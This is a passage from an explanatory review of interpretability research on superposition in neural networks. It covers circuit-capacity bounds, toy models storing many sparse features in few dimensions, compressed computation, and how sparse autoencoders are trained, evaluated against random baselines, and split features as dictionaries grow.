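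Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025). It places T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network m neurons wide. The maximum number of circuits is then roughly

T ≈ m²/(k²d²),

again up to logarithmic factors. Storing the circuits' variables without computing on them would allow about (1/d) × e^(m/(8kd)) sets of d features. Take a network 10,000 neurons wide, circuits 4 wide and ten of them active. Giving each circuit its own neurons leaves room for 2,500. With all hidden constants set to 1, the formulas allow 62,500 circuits to be computed and about nine trillion sets of variables to be stored.

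The growth of noise in this example shows why computation is so much harder than storage. In the first layer, active circuits leak into inactive ones that share some of their neurons, and the typical error is √(kd/m), or about 0.06 on a scale where the signal is 1. In the next layer, these errors flow back into the active circuits. The weights of inactive circuits are still present, so all 62,500 circuits contribute, and together they multiply the error by √(Td/m) = 5, to about 0.3. If the error grew fivefold at every layer, it would soon exceed the signal.

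Linsefors and Bushnaq stop this growth by requiring each inactive circuit to stay at zero when it receives a little noise. A ReLU can do this because its output is zero for all negative inputs. The error in inactive circuits then stays near 0.06, while the error in active ones grows only with the square root of the number of layers, reaching about 0.6 by the fifth layer in this example. Each circuit must also use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, because any neuron that passes a signal also passes noise.

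The arrangement was hard to use in a network of modest size. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a test in which researchers set the weights by hand so that each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector through six layers. Plain rotations don't filter out small amounts of noise, so each circuit needed an extra on/off signal, which took up two of its four neurons. In a network 1,000 neurons wide, it was hard to fit 500 circuits, twice the 250 that separate neurons would have allowed. The main failure was that inactive circuits switched on by mistake. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers said the method works when T(d/m)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the number of neurons per circuit and m is the width of the network. At a width of 1,000, that means fewer than 250 circuits, so superposition offers no gain. At a width of 10,000, the limit would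 be 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as separate neurons would allow.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* gives an arrangement with no error, even in the intermediate layers, provided that exactly one circuit is active. It divides each layer into blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of them. The active circuit's data move back and forth between its two blocks, while large negative biases turn off all the others. A hundred blocks form 4,950 pairs, so there can be many more circuits than blocks. The number of weights still limits the number of circuits, and the author has not extended the method to several circuits active at once.

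### Whether training finds these solutions

The upper limits hold however a network got its weights, but the constructions show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Bushnaq and Mendel note that what a network learns depends heavily on which solutions training favours, and they don't know whether real data are sparse in a way that would encourage sparsely active circuits. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

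Training can produce some computation in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues showed with a small network that computes absolute values, but the result may differ from the version theorists devised. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network trained on the pairwise AND problem that learned a dense circuit, which approximates each AND with a weighted sum over many neurons. Its first-layer weights took only two values, yet replacing them with fixed random ones and retraining the rest gave a similar pattern and increased the loss only by a constant factor. This result is closer to the theorem about random layers than to the carefully wired constructions.

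Part of the reason may be that such a network has only one layer of computation. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's analysis, the largest errors first appear in the second layer, so a one-layer network doesn't have to suppress them. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that circuits in one-layer toy networks were not limited to a few neurons until she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network.

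Large models may also not need a separate circuit for each thing they know. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", and *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that a model could handle all such prompts with one shared set of neurons. The model would then have much less need to approach the theoretical limit. In 2026 Linsefors went further and argued against superposition in MLP neurons.

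## Small trained networks whose features are known

Researchers can most easily check whether training produces superposition by using a network whose features they chose themselves. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues generated random lists x to serve as the larger network's activations, treated each entry as a feature, and trained a narrower network to store and reproduce each list. Nobody has to search for the features of such a network, because column i of W is the direction of feature i.

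### Storing twenty features in five dimensions

Each entry of x is active with probability p, in which case it is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network compresses the list to h = Wx and then uses the same weights to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here b is a list of adjustable numbers called biases, one for each output. Training minimises a weighted squared error,

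L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

summed over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first experiment had n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30% less than the one before. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

The linear network always kept the five most important features, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when all features were always active. As the features became rarer, it began to store some of the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When the features were rarest, even the most important ones shared dimensions. A larger network, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ, showed much the same pattern.

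When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores depends on how often they are active. If the features are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

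### Why the ReLU makes the difference

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out this case for features that are 0 or 1, each active independently with probability p. The network can use its one dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It then makes an error of 1 whenever the second feature is active, so its average squared error is p.

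Alternatively, the two features can share the dimension, with W = (1, −1). The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and reads the features back as h and −h.

| Active features | h | Output without ReLU | Squared error | Output with ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second | −1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 2 |

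Without the ReLU, the average error is 2p(1 − p) + 2p² = 2p, which is twice the error from dropping a feature, however rare the features are. Better weights and a bias can reduce the error from sharing to that of dropping a feature, but no lower. With the ReLU, the only error comes from inputs where both features are active. The average is then 2p², which is less than the error from dropping a feature, p, whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the average error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with dropping, or 0.0475 if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of 0.

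A poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent. In this example, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, whatever p is, while the ReLU readout recovers about 95% at p = 0.05.

For linear networks with more features, Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues:

L ~ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

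Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as more features get directions of length 1. The second grows with every overlap, positive or negative. In a linear network, this increase always cancels the gain from storing more than m features, so the network can do no better than to keep the m most important ones.

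With a ReLU, if only feature i is active, at strength 1, the loss from its overlap with feature j becomes Iⱼ × ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now add no loss, and a slightly negative bias removes the loss from small positive overlaps too. The pentagon needs such a bias because neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is positive. The remaining loss comes from inputs with several active features, and such inputs become rare as p falls.

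### Sharp switches and large networks

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, keeping the first at 1, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. The trained networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

The on/off example shows why. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it gives a loss of pI, dropping the first gives p, and sharing gives p²(1 + I). For I = 0.1, sharing has the lowest loss only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. When p falls below that threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps directly from 0 to −1. The exact boundaries depend on the setup. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation by Tom McGrath for a network without biases, which found another outcome. When both features are common and important, both weights are about 0.71,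 so the network stores only the sum of the features.

Elhage and colleagues had some hope that superposition could be eliminated, because the sharp switches seemed to show that it did not occur at all under some conditions. Large networks change less abruptly as they get wider. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all the features were statistically identical. The share of stored features rose smoothly with width until it reached 100%. The width needed to store them all grows like k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. This is the same form as the compressed-sensing limit. Here the required width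 is about 265 times a constant of order one. Every network they trained in this series stored more features than it had dimensions.

Large networks also lack the tidy shapes of small ones. Elhage and colleagues had found triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and suspected that these were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, studied large networks in which all features are equally common and equally important. In one network with 512 features, each active on 4.5% of inputs, every feature's output was close to

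ReLU(1.29 × (x + noise) − 0.18),

where the noise is the combined interference from all the other features. The bias of −0.18 removes small false signals, along with real ones below about 0.14, and the factor 1.29 compensates for what the bias takes away from stronger ones. The loss depends only on these two numbers and the size of the noise. Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand that gets these three quantities right, and it performed as well as the trained networks. Which particular features overlap makes no difference.

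Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that random directions come within 0.05% of the lowest average interference possible with any linear readout. Low average interference is therefore weak evidence that training has organised the directions.

Unlike the features in these experiments, real features are unlikely to be independent. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, the networks tended to place them at right angles, which avoids interference where it would occur most often. When a network had too little room for both features in a pair, it stored their sum as one feature and lost the difference. So even a toy network does not always represent the same features that the researchers put into the data.

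### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues tested computation, as opposed to storage, by training a network to output the absolute value of every feature, with active features now ranging from −1 to 1. The input and output lists stand for layers of the idealized larger network, and the hidden layer h between them stands for the observed model:

h = ReLU(W₁x),  y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

A network can compute the absolute value of a feature exactly with two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The main experiment had 100 features, where feature i had importance 0.8ⁱ, and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, features shared neurons and the network represented more features than it had neurons.

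At intermediate levels of sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay pure, while some other neurons became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so they would look pure to anyone who examined only their strongest activations. Researchers had already seen both patterns in large vision and language models.

Elhage and colleagues traced how one of these networks shares a neuron between two features. Suppose a neuron handles the positive side of feature A and the negative side of feature B. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1, each feature causes a false reading of 1 for the other. The trained network instead used input weights like 2 and −½ and output weights like ½ and 2.

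If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2. This adds 2 × ½ = 1 to the output for A, which is correct, and 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for B, which is badly wrong. If B is −1, the activation is ½. This adds 1 to the output for B, again correct, and only ¼ to the output for A. Nearly all the interference now falls on B. A second neuron subtracts a large amount from B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The network loses B's value when B is active while A is positive, but this is rare if the features are sparse.

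### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Elhage and colleagues could not measure how much extra computation the sharing allowed, because making features rarer changes the task, and losses on different tasks aren't comparable. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model called "compressed computation" that had a fixed benchmark. Its 50 ReLU neurons were supposed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, whose values ranged from −1 to 1.

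The benchmark is a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and outputs zero for the other 50. For each ignored function, the squared error is zero when the input is negative and x² when it is positive. The average of x² over positive inputs is ⅓, and half the inputs are positive, so the average error is ½ × ⅓, or about 0.167. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is about 0.083. The trained network had an error of about 0.06 and seemed to treat all 100 functions alike, which looked like computation in superposition.

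Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, give a different explanation, which they first posted in June 2025. Braun's network also adds its input back to its output, after sending it through a 1,000-dimensional space where each feature has a random direction. These directions aren't exactly at right angles, so a little of every feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore have to compensate for the leak as well as compute the ReLUs. The setup is equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

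ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the correction for the leak.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the benchmark on sparse inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to the benchmark, so M did more than help training find a good solution. Up to a point, a larger M gave a larger advantage. They have not fully worked out what the trained weights do, but these tests make it likely that the gain came from fitting M.

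The choice of loss may explain why the network did not learn to share its neurons once M was removed. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. Under the fourth power of the error, the hundred small errors together add only a hundredth as much as the large one, which favours computing every function slightly wrong over ignoring half of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tried both losses on the task without the leak. Squared error again produced a network that computed 50 functions well and ignored the other 50. The fourth-power loss produced a network that computed all 100 about equally well, and the benchmark's fourth-power loss was about 28 times higher than this network's. Every exponent they tried above 2 had a similar effect. Each feature activated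 between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of a second feature, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and found a similarly large difference between the two losses.

Squared error was enough to produce superposition in the absolute-value network, probably because that network's final ReLU removes negative interference. The compressed-computation network has no ReLU after its output weights, and without one, sharing never beat dropping a feature in the two-feature example. Whether superposition appears therefore depends on the readout and the loss as well as on sparsity. A result of "100 functions with 50 neurons" is not enough to identify superposition, because several mechanisms are consistent with a layer much narrower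 than its number of features, according to *The Ball and the Box* (2026).

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are also ambiguous evidence. In the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues, a neuron that fires for two of the four features, A and B, has a lower loss than one that fires for A alone (0.69 against 0.82). When the neuron for A alone fires, only one next token is possible, but the other three quarters of the time three tokens are possible, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3. The neuron for A and B always leaves two possible tokens, so its loss is ln 2.

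The advantage of the mixed neuron grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features, a pure neuron reduces the loss by only about 0.008 compared with having no neuron, while a mixed neuron that fires for half of them reduces it by 0.69. The mixed neuron helps more for the same reason that, in a guessing game, halving the possibilities helps more than guessing a single answer.

The mixed neuron has the same activation for A as for B, so no method could split it into two features. The mixed neuron's advantage disappears if the model is instead trained on the squared error of its predicted probabilities. In the four-feature example, the pure neuron and the mixed neuron then both have a loss of exactly ½.

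Mixed neurons can also arise by chance in a network with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights sometimes push several features towards the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep them there.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish the hypothesis. Recovering more distinct features from a layer than it has dimensions would be stronger evidence.

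### From toy networks to language models

The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition when there are many sparse features and the task rewards representing them all. Whether a language model has a list of true features is an open question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition can be measured exactly in toy models but not in real ones, because measuring it requires knowing the true features. The toy networks also have at most one hidden layer of neurons, and their losses differ from the one used to train language models. In the compressed-computation task, changing the exponent of the loss was enough to make superposition appear or disappear.

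Elhage and colleagues argued that their toy models are relevant because they reproduce patterns seen in real networks, such as having both pure and mixed neurons. They expected superposition to carry over to real models, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes. The resemblance supports the hypothesis only weakly, because mixed neurons have other possible causes.

Toy networks and language models can be compared more quantitatively by how their loss falls with width, m. In toy networks wide enough to store every feature, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found a similar relationship in language models with public weights, where the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). But Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions,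 so the match doesn't test whether earlier layers compute with overlapping features.

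## Sparse autoencoders as a way to recover the larger network

If h = Wx holds for a layer, x contains the activations of the idealized larger network, but researchers can record only h. They use dictionary learning to estimate both W and x from many recorded values of h.

Older methods alternate between holding the directions fixed while searching for the best sparse combination for each vector, and adjusting the directions. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which replaces the search with a single calculation that takes little compute, so it can process billions of vectors.

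### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the input, and only a few of its hidden units, called latents, should be active at once. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of latent activations f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

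f = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ),  ĥ = W_d f + b.

The columns of W_d are the learned directions, so W_d is an estimate of W, and f is an estimate of x. The offset b accounts for the typical activation vector not being zero. The biases bₑ give each latent its own threshold, which can remove small amounts of interference. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over all the activation vectors.

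The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. With this term alone, the SAE might learn nothing useful, because an autoencoder with twice as many latents as input dimensions can reconstruct its input perfectly by using one latent for the positive side of each coordinate and one for the negative side. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number usually doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The decoder's columns are fixed at length 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the columns longer.

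The penalty also makes active latents too weak. A commenter on an early SAE report gave the example of a single latent that should equal 2, with λ = 1. The loss for a guess g is (2 − g)² + g, which is lowest at g = 1.5. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents and sets the others to zero.

Nobody knows how many features a layer has, so the width of the dictionary is a guess. If it is too narrow, there isn't a latent for every feature. A very wide one takes a lot of compute to train. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 times as many latents as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

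An SAE's encoder is deliberately simple, using only weighted sums and a nonlinear function. When feature directions overlap, like three arrows in a plane, it can misjudge feature strengths that a proper search would get right. But an MLP layer also starts with weighted sums and a nonlinear function, so the model's own neurons could plausibly detect anything the encoder can. They may not be able to detect everything a stronger search would find.

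### From artificial data to Claude

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial 256-dimensional activation vectors from 512 known directions, about five of which were active at a time. They thought an SAE might find directions that reconstructed the vectors well but weren't the true ones. To their slight surprise, it recovered the true directions almost completely, even with up to eight times as many latents as true directions. This worked only when the sparsity penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. When the penalty was too low, the SAE could still reconstruct the vectors well but found the wrong directions.

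The same method gave unclear results on a small language model. SAEs of different sizes often learned different features, which had not happened with the artificial data. The report tentatively suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough, and regretted giving a number because many people seemed to read too much into it.

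Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had more success with the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To rate each latent automatically, they had GPT-4 describe what five pieces of text that strongly activated it had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

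In the early layers, latents scored much better than the stream's coordinates, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19.

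Cunningham and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so interpretable latents are not in themselves a sign that a layer has more features than dimensions. They also found that accuracy changed smoothly with sparsity as they varied the penalty, with no visible point that marked the right number of active latents. They saw this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

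Cunningham and colleagues' method worked less well on MLP neurons. So many latents never activated that there were sometimes fewer active latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few weeks later, got overcomplete dictionaries from an MLP layer by using much more data and repeatedly resetting inactive latents during training. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues had used at most 50 million vectors.

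Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 latents. One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate this latent, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds mainly to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations are most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the examples that activate it.

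To find out whether such latents were typical, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, since many mixed neurons look pure when they are most active. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the neuron represented.

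Bricken and colleagues also tested how well the model predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP layer's real activations. The reconstruction avoided 79% of the loss in performance caused by removing the layer, and an SAE with 131,072 latents avoided 94.5%. They consider such percentages too generous, because a model with no MLP layer is a very poor baseline.

Finally, they trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and gave it its own SAE. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Some of this difference may be because there were eight times as many latents as neurons to choose from. Since both models learned from the same text, shared latents could also reflect patterns in the text as well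 as a shared way of processing it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. By then SAEs were a standard tool, and researchers usually judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how easy their latents were to describe.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has no learned features, so a good test of an SAE should give such a model a poor score. Bricken and colleagues tried this by shuffling the weights of their transformer. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does. But they report in an appendix that the shuffled model had the higher median automated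 score, because latents that respond to one token are very easy to describe.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did a much larger comparison, using Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. Only one of these two versions kept the trained starting vectors for the tokens. As a control, they ran the trained models on noise, using a new random vector for every token, even when the same word appeared twice.

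They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams, on 100 million tokens each. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which tokens would activate them. The prediction scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control. The same was broadly true of standard measures of reconstruction quality.

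The latents themselves were different, though. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to one token or a few. For example, one latent in the middle of an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant running shoes, medical simulators or people who train others. A latent in a trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Both kinds can be easy to describe, so an average score does not show the difference.

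Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the text already contains sparse structure, which a random network passes on. For example, if h = Wx, multiplying by a matrix A gives Ah = (AW)x, so the directions change but the sparse list x stays the same. A transformer's input already has this form. Pythia has about 50,000 possible tokens, and its smallest model gives each one a fixed 512-dimensional vector. The list x can record which token is present, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The noise control destroys this structure because its tokens have no fixed vectors.

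The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on the output. The results differed surprisingly little between input made of sparse features and input that was just noise. A random MLP also made ordinary word vectors easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues don't know which explanation matters more in the transformers.

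The revised version of the paper says that SAEs may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average score does not prove that they have. A sparse, overcomplete description of a layer can be accurate and easy to read even if the model has learned nothing, so finding one is only weak evidence that training has produced a compressed version of a larger network.

Another problem with automated scores is that most of their variation comes from choices such as the text used, the examples drawn and the model that writes the descriptions, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

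### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The model was Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and the SAEs had 73,728 latents. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

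The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. In one comparison, their latents had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and they explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. The versions with a fully random decoder or encoder explained only about 60%. But they did well on a test of how well the best single latent predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and the SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

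The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it may seem, because these SAEs could learn a great deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But the result does show that the usual tests don't distinguish a latent that points exactly along a feature from one that points only roughly towards it.

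Korznikov and colleagues also ran a much harder version of the 2022 experiment with artificial data. They put n = 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about k = 20 active at a time. The compressed-sensing quantity k ln(n/k) is about 101, roughly equal to the number of dimensions. In the 2022 experiment it was about 23, with 256 dimensions.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 out of 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language, every type explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the other types found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering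 the larger network's neurons.

Some tests better distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from an image model with concepts that people had labelled in the pictures. The matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, but another measure rose for the untrained SAE.

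### What a latent does to the output

An SAE is trained only on activations, so it has no information about how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent has a sensible effect on the model's output, the SAE must have learned more than a pattern in the text. Bricken and colleagues considered these effects their main evidence that latents reflect the model as well as the data.

In a one-layer transformer, a latent's effect on the output is easy to calculate from the later weights, which determine which next tokens it makes more likely. The Arabic latent promotes Arabic characters. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce text that fitted the latent's description. Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to judge from a latent's description which tokens it would promote. The median accuracy was 74% for latents, 53% for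 neurons and 50% for latents from the shuffled model, the same as guessing. This test therefore distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one, which the automated scores for what activates a latent had not done.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a model with many layers on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be "Bob". They then edited the model's activations to make it predict a different name. This took fewer changes when they edited latents than when they edited directions from a standard statistical method.

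A latent's effect on the output still doesn't show that its direction is exactly right. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing latents could make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at most sparsity settings, and SAEs with random directions scored around 0.6. But the soft-frozen SAEs did as well as the fully trained ones, and sometimes better. A latent can therefore be useful for changing the model's behaviour without corresponding to one neuron of the idealized larger network.

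Another way to check a latent is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and see whether the same latent reappears. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs this way on the same layer of GPT-2. Latents that reappeared in nearly every run tended to have higher automated scores than those that almost never did, and removing them harmed the model's predictions more.

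## How learned features change with dictionary size and random seed

If a model has one fixed list of features, larger dictionaries should keep the latents of smaller ones, and dictionaries trained from different random seeds should match. Both predictions are only partly true, and researchers disagree about whether this is because sparse autoencoders are flawed or because models have no such list.

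### How latents split

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent that was active on base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. Three latents together covered such strings in the dictionary with 4,096 latents, and many more did in the one with 16,384. The researchers called this feature splitting.

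One of the three latents responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third made no sense until the strings that activate it most were decoded and found to contain readable text, unlike those that most activate the other two. The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in what comes next. The tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into the same token, so another digit never follows a token made of digits. Accordingly, the digit latent supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

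When Bricken and colleagues traced a group of latents for technical writing from smaller to larger dictionaries, the latents merged as well as split.

### Finer features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of narrow "true features". On this view, the model stores similar features in nearly the same direction because they have similar effects on its output, and a small dictionary covers each cluster of them with one latent. Choosing the wrong size would do little harm, since a small dictionary summarizes a larger one, but the list of features would become stable only as the dictionary grew without limit.

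Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that split latents are more likely to be combinations of features, which SAEs learn because they are rewarded for sparsity. We can calculate the size of this reward for Smith's coloured shapes, which a dictionary can represent with six basic latents or nine combined ones. Suppose the six basic directions are at right angles to each other, and the colour and shape each have strength 1. A red square then activates either two basic latents, with a total activation of 2, or one combined latent, which points halfway between "red" and "square" and has an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the one with nine latents is sparser, both in the number of active latents and in their total activation.

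An SAE can also learn combinations of common features in place of rare features. Till imagines a model with three features, two of which are common and often occur together. An SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature alone and one for the pair, and miss the rare feature. A wider SAE could represent the rare feature, but it may instead learn more combinations of the two common features at different relative strengths.

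*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on a toy network with two dimensions and four features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. The network stored the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs mostly learned the four diagonals, each of which combines one colour with one shape, and changing the learning rate or the penalty rarely helped. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, more of the SAEs found the true features, but still not reliably.

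This toy network is an extreme case because it has as many combinations as features, so an SAE needs no extra latents to learn the combinations. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, an SAE would need 200 latents for the individual features but 10,000 for the combinations, most of which would rarely be active. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the true features when many combinations are possible.

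Some combinations may also be real features of the model. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics, and accepted that their penalty might be producing some of them. But a one-layer model that stored "the" and "physics" separately could only add their effects, favouring words that tend to follow "the" and words that are common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction, such as "Lagrangian" or "spacetime". The idealized larger network might therefore contain some neurons for combinations, so a latent that combines simpler ideas isn't necessarily an artifact of the SAE.

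### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries converge as they grow in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768, the number of dimensions in the stream, to 98,304.

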